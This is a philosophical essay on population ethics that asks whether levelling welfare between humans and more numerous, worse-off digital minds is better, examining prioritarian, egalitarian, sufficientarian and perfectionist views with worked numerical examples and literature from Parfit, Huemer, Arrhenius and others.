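Prioritarians hold that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Tarsney and Thomas (2020), in *Non-Additive Axiologies in Large Worlds*, give the general form of this view, which converts each individual's welfare *w* into a value *f*(*w*) and adds up the values. The function *f* always rises with welfare, but less steeply at higher levels. If *f* is the square root, for example, one more unit of welfare for a digital mind at 10 is worth about 2.8 times as much as one more unit for a human at 80.

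In the move from A+ to B, each human's priority-weighted value falls from 8.94 to 4.47 and each digital mind's rises from 3.16 to 4.47. The human's loss is about 3.4 times the digital mind's gain. In plain welfare, it is six times the gain. Four digital minds per human are therefore enough to make the equal outcome better on the priority-weighted view, while a total utilitarian would need more than six. With nine per human, the digital minds' combined gain in priority-weighted value is about 2.6 times the human's loss.

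Any function *f* that always rises, but less and less steeply, ranks A+ and B the same way as the square root does. Because *f* rises less and less steeply, dividing a fixed total equally cannot lower the sum of the values, and because *f* always rises, lifting everyone above that equal level must increase it. These are the equal-division and Pareto steps of the earlier derivation, so every prioritarian of this kind must accept the equalizing premise. Equality has no value of its own in this argument and results only from moving welfare to those for whom it counts most.

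Prioritarians must also accept levelling where the premise does not apply. With square-root weighting, an outcome with everyone at 14 is slightly better than A+, although total welfare falls from 1,700 billion to 1,400 billion. The equal welfare level that is exactly as good as A+ depends on where zero lies. Adding 100 to everyone's welfare number before weighting would raise that level from 14.0 to 16.2 on the original scale, but B would still be better than A+.

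Maximin ranks outcomes by the level of their worst-off members alone. Leximin does the same but breaks ties by comparing the second worst-off, then the third, and so on. Both rank B above A+ because the worst-off are at 20 in B and 10 in A+. Tarsney and Thomas describe leximin as a limiting case of prioritarianism in which the worse off have infinite priority. Leximin therefore ranks an outcome with everyone at 10.01 above A+, even though each human loses 69.99, each digital mind gains only 0.01, and total welfare falls by 699 billion.

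Theories that weight people by rank can come very close to leximin in a large population. Geir Asheim and Stéphane Zuber's version ranks everyone from worst-off to best-off and multiplies each person's welfare by a weight that shrinks by a constant factor with each place. Spears and Stefánsson asked how close to 1 this factor must be for adding a well-off professor not to make the present world worse. They put the professor at the 97.5th percentile of lifetime welfare, with about 182 million people better off. If those people are a little more than six times as well off as the professor, the factor must be about 0.999999999.

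Although this factor is very close to 1, the weights shrink greatly over a list as long as A+. It contains 100 billion beings, and the humans occupy the last 10 billion places, so the weight at the first human's place is about *e*<sup>−90</sup> of the weight at the start. The humans' welfare therefore has almost no influence on the value of A+, which is 10, against 20 for B. A larger factor would give them more influence, and Spears and Stefánsson think that better-off people above the professor, or a large and happy future, would require one.

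### A higher total with almost nothing for humans

The theories give different rankings when we compare B with U, an outcome that is unequal in the digital minds' favour. In U, each human is at 1 and each digital mind at 23. Compared with B, each human loses another 19 and each digital mind gains another 3. Together, the humans lose 190 billion and the digital minds gain 270 billion, which raises total welfare to 2,080 billion.

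U is better than B on total utilitarianism, and on average utilitarianism, since its average is now 20.8. It is also better on critical-level and number-dampened theories, because U and B have the same number of lives. B is still better on prioritarianism with square-root weighting, at 447 against 442, and on maximin and leximin, since the worst-off are at 20 in B and at 1 in U.

The equalizing premise does not apply to the comparison between B and U, because B, the equal outcome, has the lower total. A total utilitarian who supports the move from A+ to B therefore has no reason to stop there if the same population could reach U, where welfare is divided unequally but the total is higher. Whether U is possible depends on how much welfare each kind of mind gets from its resources.

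The same reasoning can favour humans. If each human is at 200 and each digital mind at 1, total welfare is 2,090 billion, so a total utilitarian must rank this outcome above both B and U. Nobody who supports B for the sake of the digital minds would welcome that ranking. On square-root prioritarianism, the outcome's value is only 231, far below B and even below A+.

Prioritarianism gives the worst-off being some protection, but how much depends on the weighting. If the digital minds in U were at 24 instead of 23, the square-root total would be 451 and U would be better than B. The table shows how this threshold changes as the weighting favours the worse off more strongly. The logarithm and the negative reciprocal also rise less steeply at higher levels.

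| Value of a life at welfare *w* | Everyone at one level is better than A+ if that level is above | Humans at 1 is better than B if digital minds are above |
|---|---|---|
| *w* (total utilitarianism) | 17 | 22.1 |
| √*w* | 14.0 | 23.6 |
| log *w* | 12.3 | 27.9 |
| −1/*w* | 11.0 | no level is high enough |
| leximin | 10 | no level is high enough |

With the negative reciprocal, a life's value approaches zero as its welfare rises but never reaches it. Ten billion humans at 1 contribute −10 billion, while B has a total value of −5 billion, so no improvement in the digital minds' lives could raise the total above B's. If the humans were at 4 instead of 1, digital minds above 36 would be enough. Under leximin, no level of digital welfare would be enough if the humans were anywhere below 20.

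As the priority for the worse off gets stronger down the two columns, the humans may lose more from their position in A+, and it becomes harder to push them below the digital minds. Someone worried mainly about how much the humans lose might prefer total utilitarianism to leximin, while someone worried mainly about them ending up below the digital minds should prefer leximin. All the figures would be the same if the 10 billion beings at the top of A+ were digital and the 90 billion at the bottom were human.

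The rank-weighted theory is again close to leximin. With the factor of 0.999999999, humans at welfare level 1 would occupy the first 10 billion places and have more than 99.99 per cent of the weight. The digital minds' welfare level would have to be above roughly 420,000 for that outcome to be better than B.

None of these theories values equality for its own sake. Pluralistic egalitarians, as Petersen calls them in *Egalitarianism and Repugnant Conclusions*, value both equality and welfare. They have an additional reason to prefer B to U, though a large enough difference in total welfare might outweigh it.

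### Once the digital minds exist

According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, average utilitarianism blocks the mere addition paradox "at the very first step". Critical-level utilitarianism also ranks A+ below A if the critical level is above 10. But a theory that strongly objects to creating the digital minds may still not protect the humans from the equalizing of welfare that follows.

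These theories count against A+ the many lives it contains at a low level of welfare. If those lives exist in every outcome we are comparing, the objection applies equally to all of them. An average utilitarian who opposed creating the digital minds must therefore still judge B better than A+, and U better than B. So must a critical-level utilitarian of the usual kind. The humans would be best off in A, but A is no longer among the outcomes, and these theories give the humans no claim to compensation for its loss.

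The critical-level objection can fail earlier than this. With a critical level of 12, the values of A, A+ and B are 680, 500 and 800 billion. Creating the digital minds and leaving them at 10 would be worse than A, but creating them and then levelling would be better. This happens for any critical level between 10 and about 13.3. Someone with such a view could support creating the digital minds because humans would afterwards fall to 20.

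The average view's objection is also less secure than the running case suggests, because the case includes only the humans and the digital minds. Tarsney and Thomas consider a large "background population" that exists whatever we do, such as past humans and animals or distant aliens. They prove that as this population grows, the verdicts of average utilitarianism converge to those of a critical-level theory whose critical level is the background population's average welfare. If that average is 2, adding digital minds at 10 raises the overall average once the background population exceeds 87.5 billion. Tarsney and Thomas note that the Earth has supported quintillions of insects and other animals at any one time in its recent history, though it is uncertain what welfare levels these animals have and whether insects have welfare at all. The background population doesn't affect the judgement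 that B is better than A+, because total welfare still rises by 300 billion while the number of lives stays the same.

Number-dampened theories face a similar difficulty. Spears and Stefánsson consider a version that multiplies average welfare by the number of lives raised to some power below 1. They suppose a history with two trillion people in total, whose average lifetime welfare is three times that of a well-off professor today. For the professor's existence not to make this history worse, the power must be at least 0.67. If the average is five times the professor's welfare, the power must be at least 0.80.

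If we scale values so that A has a value of 80, a power of 0.67 gives A+ a value of 79.5, so creating the digital minds makes things only slightly worse. B then has a value of about 94. A power of 0.80 gives A+ a value of 107, so the theory no longer opposes creating the digital minds. A lower power avoids this, but then the professor's existence would count against a long and prosperous history, and Spears and Stefánsson expect few people to accept that.

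Shulman and Bostrom similarly distinguish between creating digital minds and living with those that already exist. A person-affecting view may give no reason to create such minds, however happy they would be. Once the minds exist, outcomes can be better or worse for them, and Shulman and Bostrom write that the complications raised by person-affecting principles then "drop away".

They call highly resource-efficient minds "super-beneficiaries". They conclude that, from a simple utilitarian perspective and assuming everyone complies, humans ought to transfer all resources to these minds and let humanity perish if it is no longer useful to them. This conclusion goes well beyond the equalizing premise. Its result is unequal, and it combines the total view's ranking of U over B with the further utilitarian claim that we must bring about the best outcome we can.

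An average utilitarian might be even less inclined than a total utilitarian to keep humanity going. If super-beneficiaries had much better lives than any human could, each future human would lower the average. A total utilitarian would count a happy human life as adding welfare, and would object only that the same resources could produce more welfare elsewhere.

Shulman and Bostrom do not recommend the utilitarian transfer. They note that many ethical views permit people to keep their own possessions and forbid taking other people's to make the transfer. They also propose a compromise that gives 99.99 per cent of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01 per cent to humans. On the total view, this is about 99.99 per cent as good as giving super-beneficiaries everything. From an ordinary human perspective, it might be over 90 per cent as desirable as humans keeping everything, because Shulman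 and Bostrom expect digital minds to make the world enormously richer. A strict total utilitarian must still rank the complete transfer slightly higher, so they defend leaving humans a share by appealing to the possibility that one's moral theory is mistaken, respect for other moral views and the advantages of cooperation. Ng gives a more personal reason, which is that one can accept the total principle as an impartial ranking and still choose to be partial where one's own interests are at stake.

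## Egalitarian principles and their scope

Someone can prefer B to A+ because B contains more welfare, or because the gains go to the worst-off, without thinking that equality matters in itself. Egalitarians may have a further reason to prefer B, but they disagree about what makes inequality bad, and on some of their accounts moving to B might not remove anything bad. They also need to decide which beings the principle covers. If a gap between humans and digital minds is bad, then the gap between humans and mice may be bad too, and hardly anyone thinks that humans should give most of what they have to mice.

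### Inequality as bad in itself

Parfit called egalitarians "telic" if they believe that it is in itself bad for some people to be worse off than others. As O'Neill explains in *What Should Egalitarians Believe?* (2008), this belief covers everyone who ever lives, so telic egalitarians must think it bad that Stone Age hunter-gatherers were worse off than people are now. If digital minds count as people for this purpose, a gap in welfare between them and humans would be bad on this view, even if neither group knew of the other and nobody had caused the gap.

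Nearly all telic egalitarians also care about total welfare. In the running case, the move from A+ to B raises the total by 300 billion and removes all the inequality, so egalitarians who care about both prefer B however they weigh the two. The weighting matters only when total welfare and equality conflict. For example, if everyone ended at 15, total welfare would fall, but a telic egalitarian who cared enough about equality would still call the change an improvement.

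Suppose that everyone ends at 10. Each human loses 70 and no digital mind gains anything, yet telic egalitarians must say that this outcome is better than A+ in one respect. Many people find this implication absurd, and their complaint is known as the levelling down objection. *Against Equality and Priority* (Huemer 2012) recounts the main exchange about it. Temkin replied that the objection relies on the principle that nothing can be worse in any respect unless it is worse for someone, which he thinks has counterexamples unrelated to equality. Parfit thought the objection could stand without the principle. Either way, the objection does not apply to the move to B, in which 90 billion digital minds gain.

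### Counting equal and unequal pairs

The amount of inequality in A+ is less obvious. Arrhenius (2013), in *Egalitarian Concerns and Population Change*, compares two simple measures. The total measure adds up the differences in welfare between the members of every pair of individuals, and the average measure divides that sum by the number of pairs. In A+, 18 per cent of all pairs consist of a human and a digital mind, whose welfare differs by 70 units, so the average difference is 12.6.

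The two measures always agree when the number of individuals is the same, and both are zero in B. They diverge as the digital population grows. With 99 digital minds to each human instead of nine, the total measure is 11 times as high, while the average measure falls from 12.6 to about 1.4 because most pairs now consist of two digital minds. At high ratios, levelling can take away nearly all of each human's advantage. The egalitarian reason for levelling is then strongest on the total measure but has almost disappeared on the average measure. Arrhenius thinks that equal pairs should count, as they do on the average measure, but that this measure gives them too much weight.

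In *Positive Egalitarianism Reconsidered*, Arrhenius and Mosquera develop this thought into a theory. Negative egalitarians hold that unequal relations are bad and equal ones are neutral. Positive egalitarians hold that equal relations are also good, each in its own right, much as it is good rather than neutral when people get what they deserve. The running case contains the following pairs.

| Outcome | Equal pairs (quintillions) | Unequal pairs (quintillions) |
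|---|---|---|
| A | 50 | 0 |
| A+ | 4,100 | 900 |
| B | 5,000 | 0 |

On a simple count of pairs, B is better than A+ on either view. Negative egalitarians regard A and B as equally good with respect to equality, but positive egalitarians must rank B above A, because it has a hundred times as many equal pairs. Whether they rank A+ above A depends on how much weight they give its equal and unequal pairs.

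The preference for B over A is an instance of what Mosquera calls "repugnant equality". For any equal population with very good lives, a large enough equal population with very poor lives seems better in terms of equality. Arrhenius and Mosquera reply that an outcome can be better in this respect and still worse overall. They add that the value of an equal relation might depend on how well off the two individuals are, so that no number of equal pairs with very low welfare need outweigh a certain number with very high welfare.

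This second reply has a drawback in the running case. A+ contains 50 quintillion pairs of humans who are equal at 80, and in B the same pairs are equal at only 20. If an equal pair at 80 were worth more than 19 times as much as an equal pair at 10 or 20, A+ would contain more of the value of equality than B, although its 900 quintillion unequal pairs would still count against it. Positive egalitarians who discount equality among the badly off this steeply may therefore have an egalitarian reason to oppose the levelling step.

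Perfect equality of welfare may almost never occur, and it would be hard to verify between a human and a computer system. Arrhenius and Mosquera therefore suggest that rough equality can also have positive value. In their example, a pair with welfare levels of 9 and 10 might have positive value, a pair at 8 and 10 neutral value, and a pair at 5 and 10 negative value. On this version, B could keep nearly all its egalitarian advantage even if the two groups' welfare levels differed slightly.

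### Inequality that disadvantages someone

In a paper that Huemer cites, the philosopher Andrew Mason proposed that inequality is intrinsically bad only when it disadvantages somebody. A conditional egalitarian of this kind sees nothing good in bringing everyone down to 10, because that would help nobody.

Whether the inequality in A+ disadvantages the digital minds depends on which other outcomes were possible. If the only alternative was A, they could have existed only with the humans better off than them, so it is hard to see how the gap harms them. If B was possible, each of them could have had a welfare level of 20 instead of 10. Conditional egalitarians therefore have a reason to prefer B to A+ exactly when someone could bring B about.

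There are two ways to spell this out, both awkward. On the first, how bad A+ is depends on which other outcomes are possible. Suppose engineers discover how to raise digital minds' welfare from 10 to 20, but nobody uses the discovery. A+ would then be worse than it was the day before, although nobody's life had changed. Parfit denied that the ranking of A and A+ could depend on a third possibility in this way.

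On the other, the inequality counts against A+ when we compare it with B but not with A. The ranking of any two outcomes then doesn't depend on which other outcomes are possible, but "better than" may not be transitive. A conditional egalitarian could think A+ better than A, A better than B, and B better than A+. Temkin drew a similar lesson from the mere addition paradox.

### Wrongdoing and equal standing

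Deontic egalitarians, in Parfit's terms, think that inequality is unjust rather than bad. They hold that injustice involves wrongdoing, so they object to how an inequality arose, not to the inequality itself. They have no objection in Parfit's original case, because the two groups live on opposite sides of an ocean and neither has wronged the other.

For deontic egalitarians, whether digital minds' lower welfare is wrong depends on how it came about. A company might give its digital workers lives at 10 because anxious workers are more productive, even though lives at 20 would cost the same. That seems to wrong the workers, and deontic egalitarians could demand that the company put it right. But if 10 was the best anyone could manage when the minds were created, creating them at 10 need not have wronged them, though it might be wrong to leave them there once something better became possible.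 Deontic egalitarians do not have to say in either case that B is a better outcome than A+, and they can accept the equalizing premise on other grounds.

O'Neill thinks that Parfit's distinction leaves out the most plausible form of egalitarianism, which holds that inequality is bad because of its effects. Inequality creates stigmatizing differences in status, gives some people power over others, weakens self-respect, encourages servility and damages relations between members of a society. O'Neill takes these reasons from John Rawls, T. M. Scanlon and Thomas Nagel, and thinks that most of them are part of a view of how people should live together as equals.

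*Humans, Elves, and Greenland Sharks* (Crummett 2021) describes Elizabeth Anderson's relational egalitarianism, on which egalitarians should aim at a community of equals free from oppression. They need not mind if the inhabitants of one isolated planet are better off than those of another. Equalizing welfare between humans and digital minds, as in the move from A+ to B, might change nothing that relational egalitarians care about. If humans own the digital minds in both A+ and B, the minds have better lives in B but no higher standing. Digital minds at welfare level 10 could also have the same rights as humans at level 80 and a full share in governing the society where both live.

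One might answer that welfare levels already account for humiliation and servility, as Arrhenius and Mosquera say they do for the effects of class divisions. O'Neill, however, endorses Parfit's remark that servility may be bad for people even if it neither frustrates their desires nor affects their experience. This possibility is fairly marginal for humans, since few people enjoy being servants in every part of their lives, but a designer could make a digital mind that does. Such a mind might have a welfare level of 80 on a hedonist's measure while being in exactly the relation to its owner that relational egalitarians condemn. These egalitarians could accept that B is better than A+, other things being equal, but think that other things, such as this relation, matter more.

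### Luck, choice and who should pay

Temkin traces egalitarianism to an objection to people undeservedly having less than others when they did nothing to bring this about. Luck egalitarians build on this and object to disadvantages caused by factors beyond a person's control. No digital mind chooses its own design or the circumstances in which it starts to run. If it has a welfare level of 10 for those reasons, its position is bad luck, and luck egalitarians who apply their view to outcomes will prefer B to A+.

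Copying makes the notion of choice harder to apply. Suppose a comfortable digital mind makes nine copies of itself, and all ten then share the resources that used to support one. All ten remember deciding to do this, but nine did not exist at the time. If remembering the decision makes them responsible for it, their poverty is their own doing. If it doesn't, the nine copies are victims of bad luck and the original is not, though all ten have the same memories and the same lives from then on. Human reproduction doesn't raise this problem, because children don't remember their parents' decision to have them.

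Even when the worse-off are clearly not responsible for their position, someone else may be. In *Equal Justice* (1991), the legal philosopher Eric Rakowski argued that people who decide to have a child create a new claimant to resources, and that others who had no part in the decision should not have to accept smaller shares because of it. In his view, the child is entitled to a fair share, but the parents should provide it. The argument seems stronger when a company creates a million digital minds in an afternoon.

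It also leads to a very different outcome from B. Suppose that one billion of the 10 billion humans created all the digital minds and that only they must give up welfare. In the move from A+ to B, digital minds gain 1.5 units for each unit that humans lose. At that rate, lowering the creators from 80 to 20 would raise each digital mind only from 10 to 11. The other nine billion humans would stay at 80.

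So a luck egalitarian who follows Rakowski must leave the digital minds with most of their undeserved disadvantage, because removing it would impose an undeserved loss on nine billion bystanders. This argument concerns who has a claim against whom, so it doesn't show that B is a worse outcome than A+. The bystanders' case is also weaker in the version of the addition step where the digital minds' work raises every human's welfare from 80 to 81, because people who share in the profits are not quite bystanders.

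### From mice to digital minds

A typical mouse has far less welfare over its lifetime than a typical human. If inequality of welfare is bad no matter whose welfare is compared, egalitarians seem committed to transferring huge amounts of resources from humans to mice. Peter Vallentyne raised this difficulty in *Of Mice and Men* (2005) and called it the "problematic conclusion".

Shelly Kagan used the same thought to argue against unitarianism, his name for the view that humans and animals have equal moral status. As Crummett reports, Kagan imagines public policies that shift resources from people to mice, snakes, birds and frogs, such as leaving out expensive cheeses for the mice. He finds it absurd that morality might require this, and he thinks unitarians can't avoid that implication if they care about distribution at all. He argues that prioritarians and others face the same difficulty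 as egalitarians.

Actual transfers to mice are a bigger problem for telic egalitarians than for the equalizing premise. Cheese adds little to a mouse's welfare, and closing the gap would probably reduce human welfare by far more than it raised the welfare of mice. Total welfare would then fall, so the premise would not apply. Crummett makes a similar point in defence of unitarians, citing Brouwer and van der Deijl (2020), in *All Animals Are Equal, But Some More Than Others?*. As long as distribution does not take absolute precedence over the amount of welfare, a much larger benefit to a human can outweigh a tiny one to a mouse. This reply does not apply to the running case, where digital minds gain more than humans lose. It also would not help much in practice if benefiting digital minds turned out to take few resources.

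Kagan's own solution distinguishes moral standing from moral status, as Brouwer and van der Deijl explain. A being has standing if it counts in its own right, and standing does not come in degrees. Status governs how others should treat the being, and it can vary. Kagan holds that mice have standing but a lower status than humans, and therefore weaker claims to a fair distribution. He thinks status depends mainly on psychological capacities, so a digital mind as capable as a human should have the same status, and his solution does not protect humans against its claims. Digital minds with greater capacities might even have a higher status than humans.

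Less capable digital minds might have high moral status on Kagan's view too, because he also counts the capacities that an individual can develop and those it could have had if things had gone differently. Counting these capacities lets him give high status to a newborn baby or a human with irreversible brain damage. A simple digital mind might need only a software update to reason as well as a human, or its developers might easily have built it to do so. Kagan could try to distinguish its potential from a baby's, but he would need to explain which changes count as development and which create a new mind.

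Others would limit equality to members of the same kind. On this view, inequality among humans matters, and so does inequality among elves, but inequality between humans and elves is not objectionable. Crummett uses elves because, in fantasy stories, they are about as clever as humans but live many times longer. This makes them a better analogy than mice for digital minds with human capacities and unequal lives. Readers of these stories don't usually think elves should give up a great deal to compensate humans for dying at 80.

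Kagan rejects the same-kind limit because there seems to be no reason for it, and Crummett offers a counterexample. Suppose that humans and elves could live equally long, but society gave elves the resources for a long life and withheld them from humans. That inequality would be objectionable even though humans and elves are different species. Crummett concludes that people's reactions to an inequality depend on its cause. They tend to discount natural inequalities and object to those that people create.

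Whether or not this tendency is justified, it gives little support to humans who want to keep their advantage over digital minds. An elf's long life is natural good fortune, but a digital mind's low welfare results from people's choices about its design, its working conditions or whether to delete it early. Crummett himself thinks inequalities involving animals more plausibly give rise to strong claims when humans have caused them. The reply that works best for mice and elves is therefore weak for digital minds, except where their creators could not have given them better lives.

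One can also accept that justice requires equality across species, as Ingmar Persson does in *A Basis for (Interspecies) Equality*. Persson begins with a well-known difficulty about human equality. Humans differ in virtually every mental and physical capacity, so anyone who says they are equals needs to explain why those differences don't matter but the differences between humans and other animals do. Arneson (1999) credits Peter Singer with the simple argument that makes this problem pressing.

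A common answer is that everyone whose capacities reach some threshold has the same status, however far above it they are. A threshold low enough to include nearly all humans and high enough to exclude mice also includes digital minds with human capacities. Making membership of the human species the criterion would exclude them, but it would also exclude the elves, and egalitarians would have to explain why species matters when race and sex do not. So egalitarians can resist transfers to mice, but they can't resist the claims of digital minds with human capacities in the same way. For digital minds with much lower capacities, the same dispute arises as for mice.

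### Huemer's three worlds

Huemer thinks that worrying about scope is unnecessary, because equality has no intrinsic value for anyone. He first argued for this in *Non-Egalitarianism* (2003), which uses three worlds, each containing two people whose lives have two halves of equal length.

| World | First person | Second person |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75, then 75 | 75, then 75 |
| 2 | 100, then 50 | 50, then 100 |
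| 3 | 100, then 100 | 50, then 50 |

Huemer argues that Worlds 1 and 2 are equally good because it does not matter how welfare is spread over a single life, and in both worlds the two people do equally well overall. Each half of World 2 is as good as each half of World 3, since each has one person at 100 and the other at 50. If the value of a world is the sum of the values of its halves, Worlds 2 and 3 are also equally good, so World 1, which is perfectly equal, is no better than World 3.

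Bou-Habib (2007), in *Equality and Value-holism*, rejects the step that adds the values of a world's two halves to get the value of the whole. A bundle of coins is worth the sum of its coins, but the value of a painting or a song is not the sum of the values of its parts, and for an egalitarian the same is true of a history. The second half of World 2 makes up for the inequality in its first half, whereas the second half of World 3 continues it.

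Huemer had expected this answer and called it the most natural one for an egalitarian. To counter it, he added World 4, which is like World 3 except that the second person has 60 units instead of 50 in the second half. An egalitarian could still prefer World 2. But suppose the first half is over and someone must choose how things continue. Taken alone, the second half of World 4 is better than that of World 2 because it contains 10 more units. So the rule "make the future best" seems to recommend World 4, while "make the world best" recommends World 2. Huemer thinks sensible rules should not conflict like this.

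Bou-Habib answers that they don't. Someone who sings the second half of a song makes it true that the whole song has been sung, and that consequence is worth considering. Likewise, choosing the second half of World 2 brings about a world in which two people have had equally good lives. Huemer objects that a person who eats a cookie does not bring about the further consequence that Napoleon lost at Waterloo and someone ate a cookie. But no valuable relation connects those two events, while egalitarians think that one does connect the two halves of World 2. This reply seems right, and it gives egalitarians good reason to deny a premise of the three-worlds argument.

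### The Pareto argument

Huemer's 2012 argument needs no such assumption about adding up parts of a history. It compares outcomes very similar to those in the mere addition argument.

| World | Original people | Added people | Total (millions) | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 101 | none | 101 | 101 |
| A+ | 1 million at 102 | 1 million at 1 | 103 | 51.5 |
| B | 1 million at 50 | 1 million at 50 | 100 | 50 |

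The first step is again benign addition. A+ is better than A because its total welfare is higher and everyone in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer it. A is better than B by what he calls the Unrepugnant Premiss, which says that of two perfectly equal populations, the one with higher total and average welfare is better. Like the equalizing premise, this premise favours the outcome with more welfare by both measures when equality gives no reason against it, but it also covers populations of different sizes.

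By transitivity, A+ is better than B, even though the same two million people exist in both, B is perfectly equal, and B's total welfare is only 3 per cent lower. If equality had any significant value, it should make B better than A+ in this case. Huemer concludes that equality has no significant value, and that a benefit does not matter more because its recipient is worse off.

Prioritarians can object that B is better than A. With square-root weighting, two lives at 50 are worth 14.1 and one life at 101 only 10.0. Huemer replies that they are assuming the view he is arguing against, and that A is better than B under every other major theory of population ethics. The prioritarian position is uncomfortable because it implies that a larger population can be better than a smaller one even when its total and average welfare are both lower. Telic egalitarians can instead deny that A+ is better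 than A, but then they prefer an outcome that nobody in either world has a self-interested reason to prefer.

Conditional egalitarians have a better reply. They can agree that A is better than B, and that A+ is better than A when those are the only possibilities, because the inequality disadvantages nobody. But when B is also possible, the inequality in A+ does disadvantage the added people, who would be at 50 instead of 1 in B, and this may make A+ worse than B.

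If the inequality counts only in the comparison with B, the three judgements form a circle and transitivity fails. Huemer argues against such circles. Suppose that three states do not affect one another and form such a circle, with X ranked above Y, Y above Z, and Z above X. Then X, Y and Z together should be better than Y, Z and X together, because each member of the first combination is better than the matching member of the second. But these are the same combination, which cannot be better than itself.

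The conditional egalitarian can avoid the circle by letting the inequality count against A+ in every comparison whenever B is possible. A+ can then fall below both A and B, and the ranking is A, B, A+. But Huemer's first premise, which holds when A and A+ are the only possibilities, can then fail once B is available. For example, creating digital minds with welfare at 1 may be fine if nobody could do better, but worse than creating none if their welfare could have been at 50. Many people would accept that as a judgement about how creators may behave, but it is harder to defend as a ranking of outcomes, for the reason Parfit gave.

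Even if Huemer's argument succeeds, it does not refute the equalizing premise. The premise does not apply to his example, because B has the lower total there, and in the running case B still has the higher total. But if the argument succeeds, the premise's supporters would lose their egalitarian and prioritarian reasons for preferring B to U, the outcome with a higher total but humans at only 1.

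## Thresholds, highest goods and groups

A person can rank A+ above B without thinking that equality is bad. In A+, 10 billion humans may have something that nobody in B has, such as enough welfare for a satisfactory life, or the best music and friendships. Fairness may also apply to groups as well as to individuals, in which case the humans' loss as a group could count for more than the digital minds' gain. But none of these reasons obviously protects humans in particular, since a digital mind could also have a satisfactory life, love music or belong to a disadvantaged group.

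### Having enough

Sufficientarians hold that what matters most is whether people have enough, with "enough" defined as a threshold on the scale of welfare. They could rank outcomes by how many individuals reach the threshold, or by the total shortfall of everyone below it, with smaller totals ranking higher.

| Threshold | Have enough in A+ (billions) | Have enough in B (billions) | Total shortfall in A+ (billions) | Total shortfall in B (billions) |
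|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 | 100 | 450 | 0 |
| 40 | 10 | 0 | 2,700 | 2,000 |

With a threshold of 15, B is better by both methods. With a threshold of 40, A+ is better by headcount, because 10 billion humans have enough there and nobody does in B. B is still better by total shortfall, because each of the 90 billion digital minds in A+ is 30 units short. A+ is better by headcount at any threshold above 20 and up to 80, while B is better by total shortfall at every threshold above 10.

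Minimizing the shortfall never ranks the equal outcome below the unequal one where the equalizing premise applies. For a fixed population, this method is equivalent to adding up everyone's welfare, counting each person's only up to the threshold. As with prioritarian weights, dividing welfare equally cannot lower this sum. But the method can produce ties. With a threshold of 10, everyone has enough in both A+ and B, so a sufficientarian needs a further principle, such as total welfare, to choose between them.

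The headcount does conflict with the premise, but it is hard to accept as a complete ranking. Suppose half of the 100 billion beings in B gave all their welfare to the other half, leaving 50 billion at 40 and 50 billion at 0. With a threshold of 40, the headcount ranks this above both B and A+. The headcount also gives humans no special protection. If 11 billion digital minds were at 40 and everyone else, including every human, were at 1, more beings would have enough than in A+, even though total welfare would be only 529 billion.

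A simpler mind might also need less for a satisfactory life. If the threshold is 40 for humans and 15 for digital minds, 90 billion beings have enough in B and 10 billion in A+, so B is better even when we count only how many beings have enough.

Rendall gives a more careful version of the idea in *Mere Addition and the Separateness of Persons*, arguing that people have an overriding interest in their lives being good enough as a whole, which depends largely on their long-term plans and projects. A person could therefore reasonably prefer one satisfactory life to any number of unsatisfactory lives lived one after another, however many small pleasures those lives contained. If lives at 80 are satisfactory and lives at 20 are not, this is a reason to rank A above B, because anyone would rather live a single life from A than any series of lives from B.

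Rendall does not think the same reasoning can justify refusing to level. He imagines that every Italian prefers a single opera performance to any amount of beer. A government choosing between opera tickets for everyone and beer for everyone should buy the tickets. But nobody thinks it should take away everyone's beer money so that one more person can go to the opera. Similarly, not everyone has a satisfactory life in A+, and the 90 billion digital minds do better in B. Rendall adds that if the worse-off group were a million times as large as the better-off one, the better-off group's preference for keeping its position could not be a million times as strong.

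So Rendall accepts that A+ is at least as good as A, that levelling A+ makes it better, and that the levelled population, B, is still worse than A. Because these judgements form a cycle, he concludes that "better than" is not transitive in such cases. His kind of threshold therefore supports the belief that A is better than B but does not challenge the equalizing premise. He also recalls Parfit's example of the opposite view, which compares Europeans whose lives are barely *well* worth living with African children whose lives are barely worth living at all. If the Europeans' lives had absolute priority, transferring anything from them to the children would make the world worse, which Parfit found hard to believe.

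Any threshold also raises the question of how a tiny difference could matter so much, since two lives on either side of it might differ only by one pricked thumb. Rendall replies that "satisfactory" is vague, like "thin". A dieter who wants to stay thin should stop eating chocolates while he is still clearly thin, even though no single chocolate would make the difference. This reply helps someone who wants to avoid a gradual decline, but it isn't needed in the running case if 80 is clearly satisfactory and 20 clearly isn't.

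Parfit (2016) describes a view that instead applies a threshold to the creation of lives, much as critical-level theories do. Such a threshold mainly affects whether A+ is better than A.

### The best things in life

Perfectionism, as Parfit presented it in 1986, is about the best things in life, not the people who are best off. These things include the best kinds of creative activity, aesthetic experience and personal relationships. Perfectionists claim that a change is for the worse if it destroys one of these things, even if it greatly benefits the people it affects.

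Parfit offered this view as a reply to his own second argument, which involves a long series of levelling steps. He supposed that the world loses Mozart's music in the first step, Haydn's in the second, Venice in the third and Verona in the fourth. A perfectionist has to object near the beginning, because towards the end the best thing left might be a bad performance of Ravel's *Boléro*, and nobody could plausibly preserve that instead of helping the worst-off.

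Whether perfectionists object to B depends on how human welfare falls from 80 to 20. In B, humans might still hear wonderful music, but only a few times in their lives. Parfit said that if people in his equal population had better music than people in A and merely heard it much less often, he would no longer believe that their world was worse. So if the best things survive in B, spread thinly over 100 billion lives, a perfectionist has no objection to the levelling step, because the view is not concerned with each human's loss of 60 units.

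Digital minds could make the best things much easier to preserve. Suppose B contained a million digital minds at level 80 who composed and performed great music, did the best science and had the closest friendships, while everyone else was just below 20. This would satisfy a perfectionist, even though every human had lost about 60 units. Some of the best things may require a human body or a human childhood, and perfectionism would then give a reason to keep humans who can enjoy them. But that might take a few million people rather than 10 billion. If digital minds could achieve art or friendship beyond anything humans can, the same view could favour keeping the digital minds in the best position, even if humans were worse off as a result.

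Parfit himself said that perfectionists need to explain how the best things compare with the relief of great suffering, and he thought we should reject the view that preventing suffering always comes second. Another difficulty he raised is that music ranges fairly smoothly from Mozart to muzak, which makes it hard to say that the best has more value than any amount of what is nearly as good. He admitted that perfectionism seemed to him "at times, crazy", but thought that, unlike the Elitist View, it was not morally monstrous.

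Huemer argues that, on this view, letting a few people hear Mozart could matter more than giving food, shelter and medical care to millions. He also cannot see where an unbridgeable gap in value would come from, since someone who has heard Mozart is only slightly better off than someone who has heard only Haydn. The fall from 80 to 20 looks less awkward, because the two lives are very different. But a perfectionist who accepts transitivity must still say which of the smaller moves between A+ and B makes things worse.

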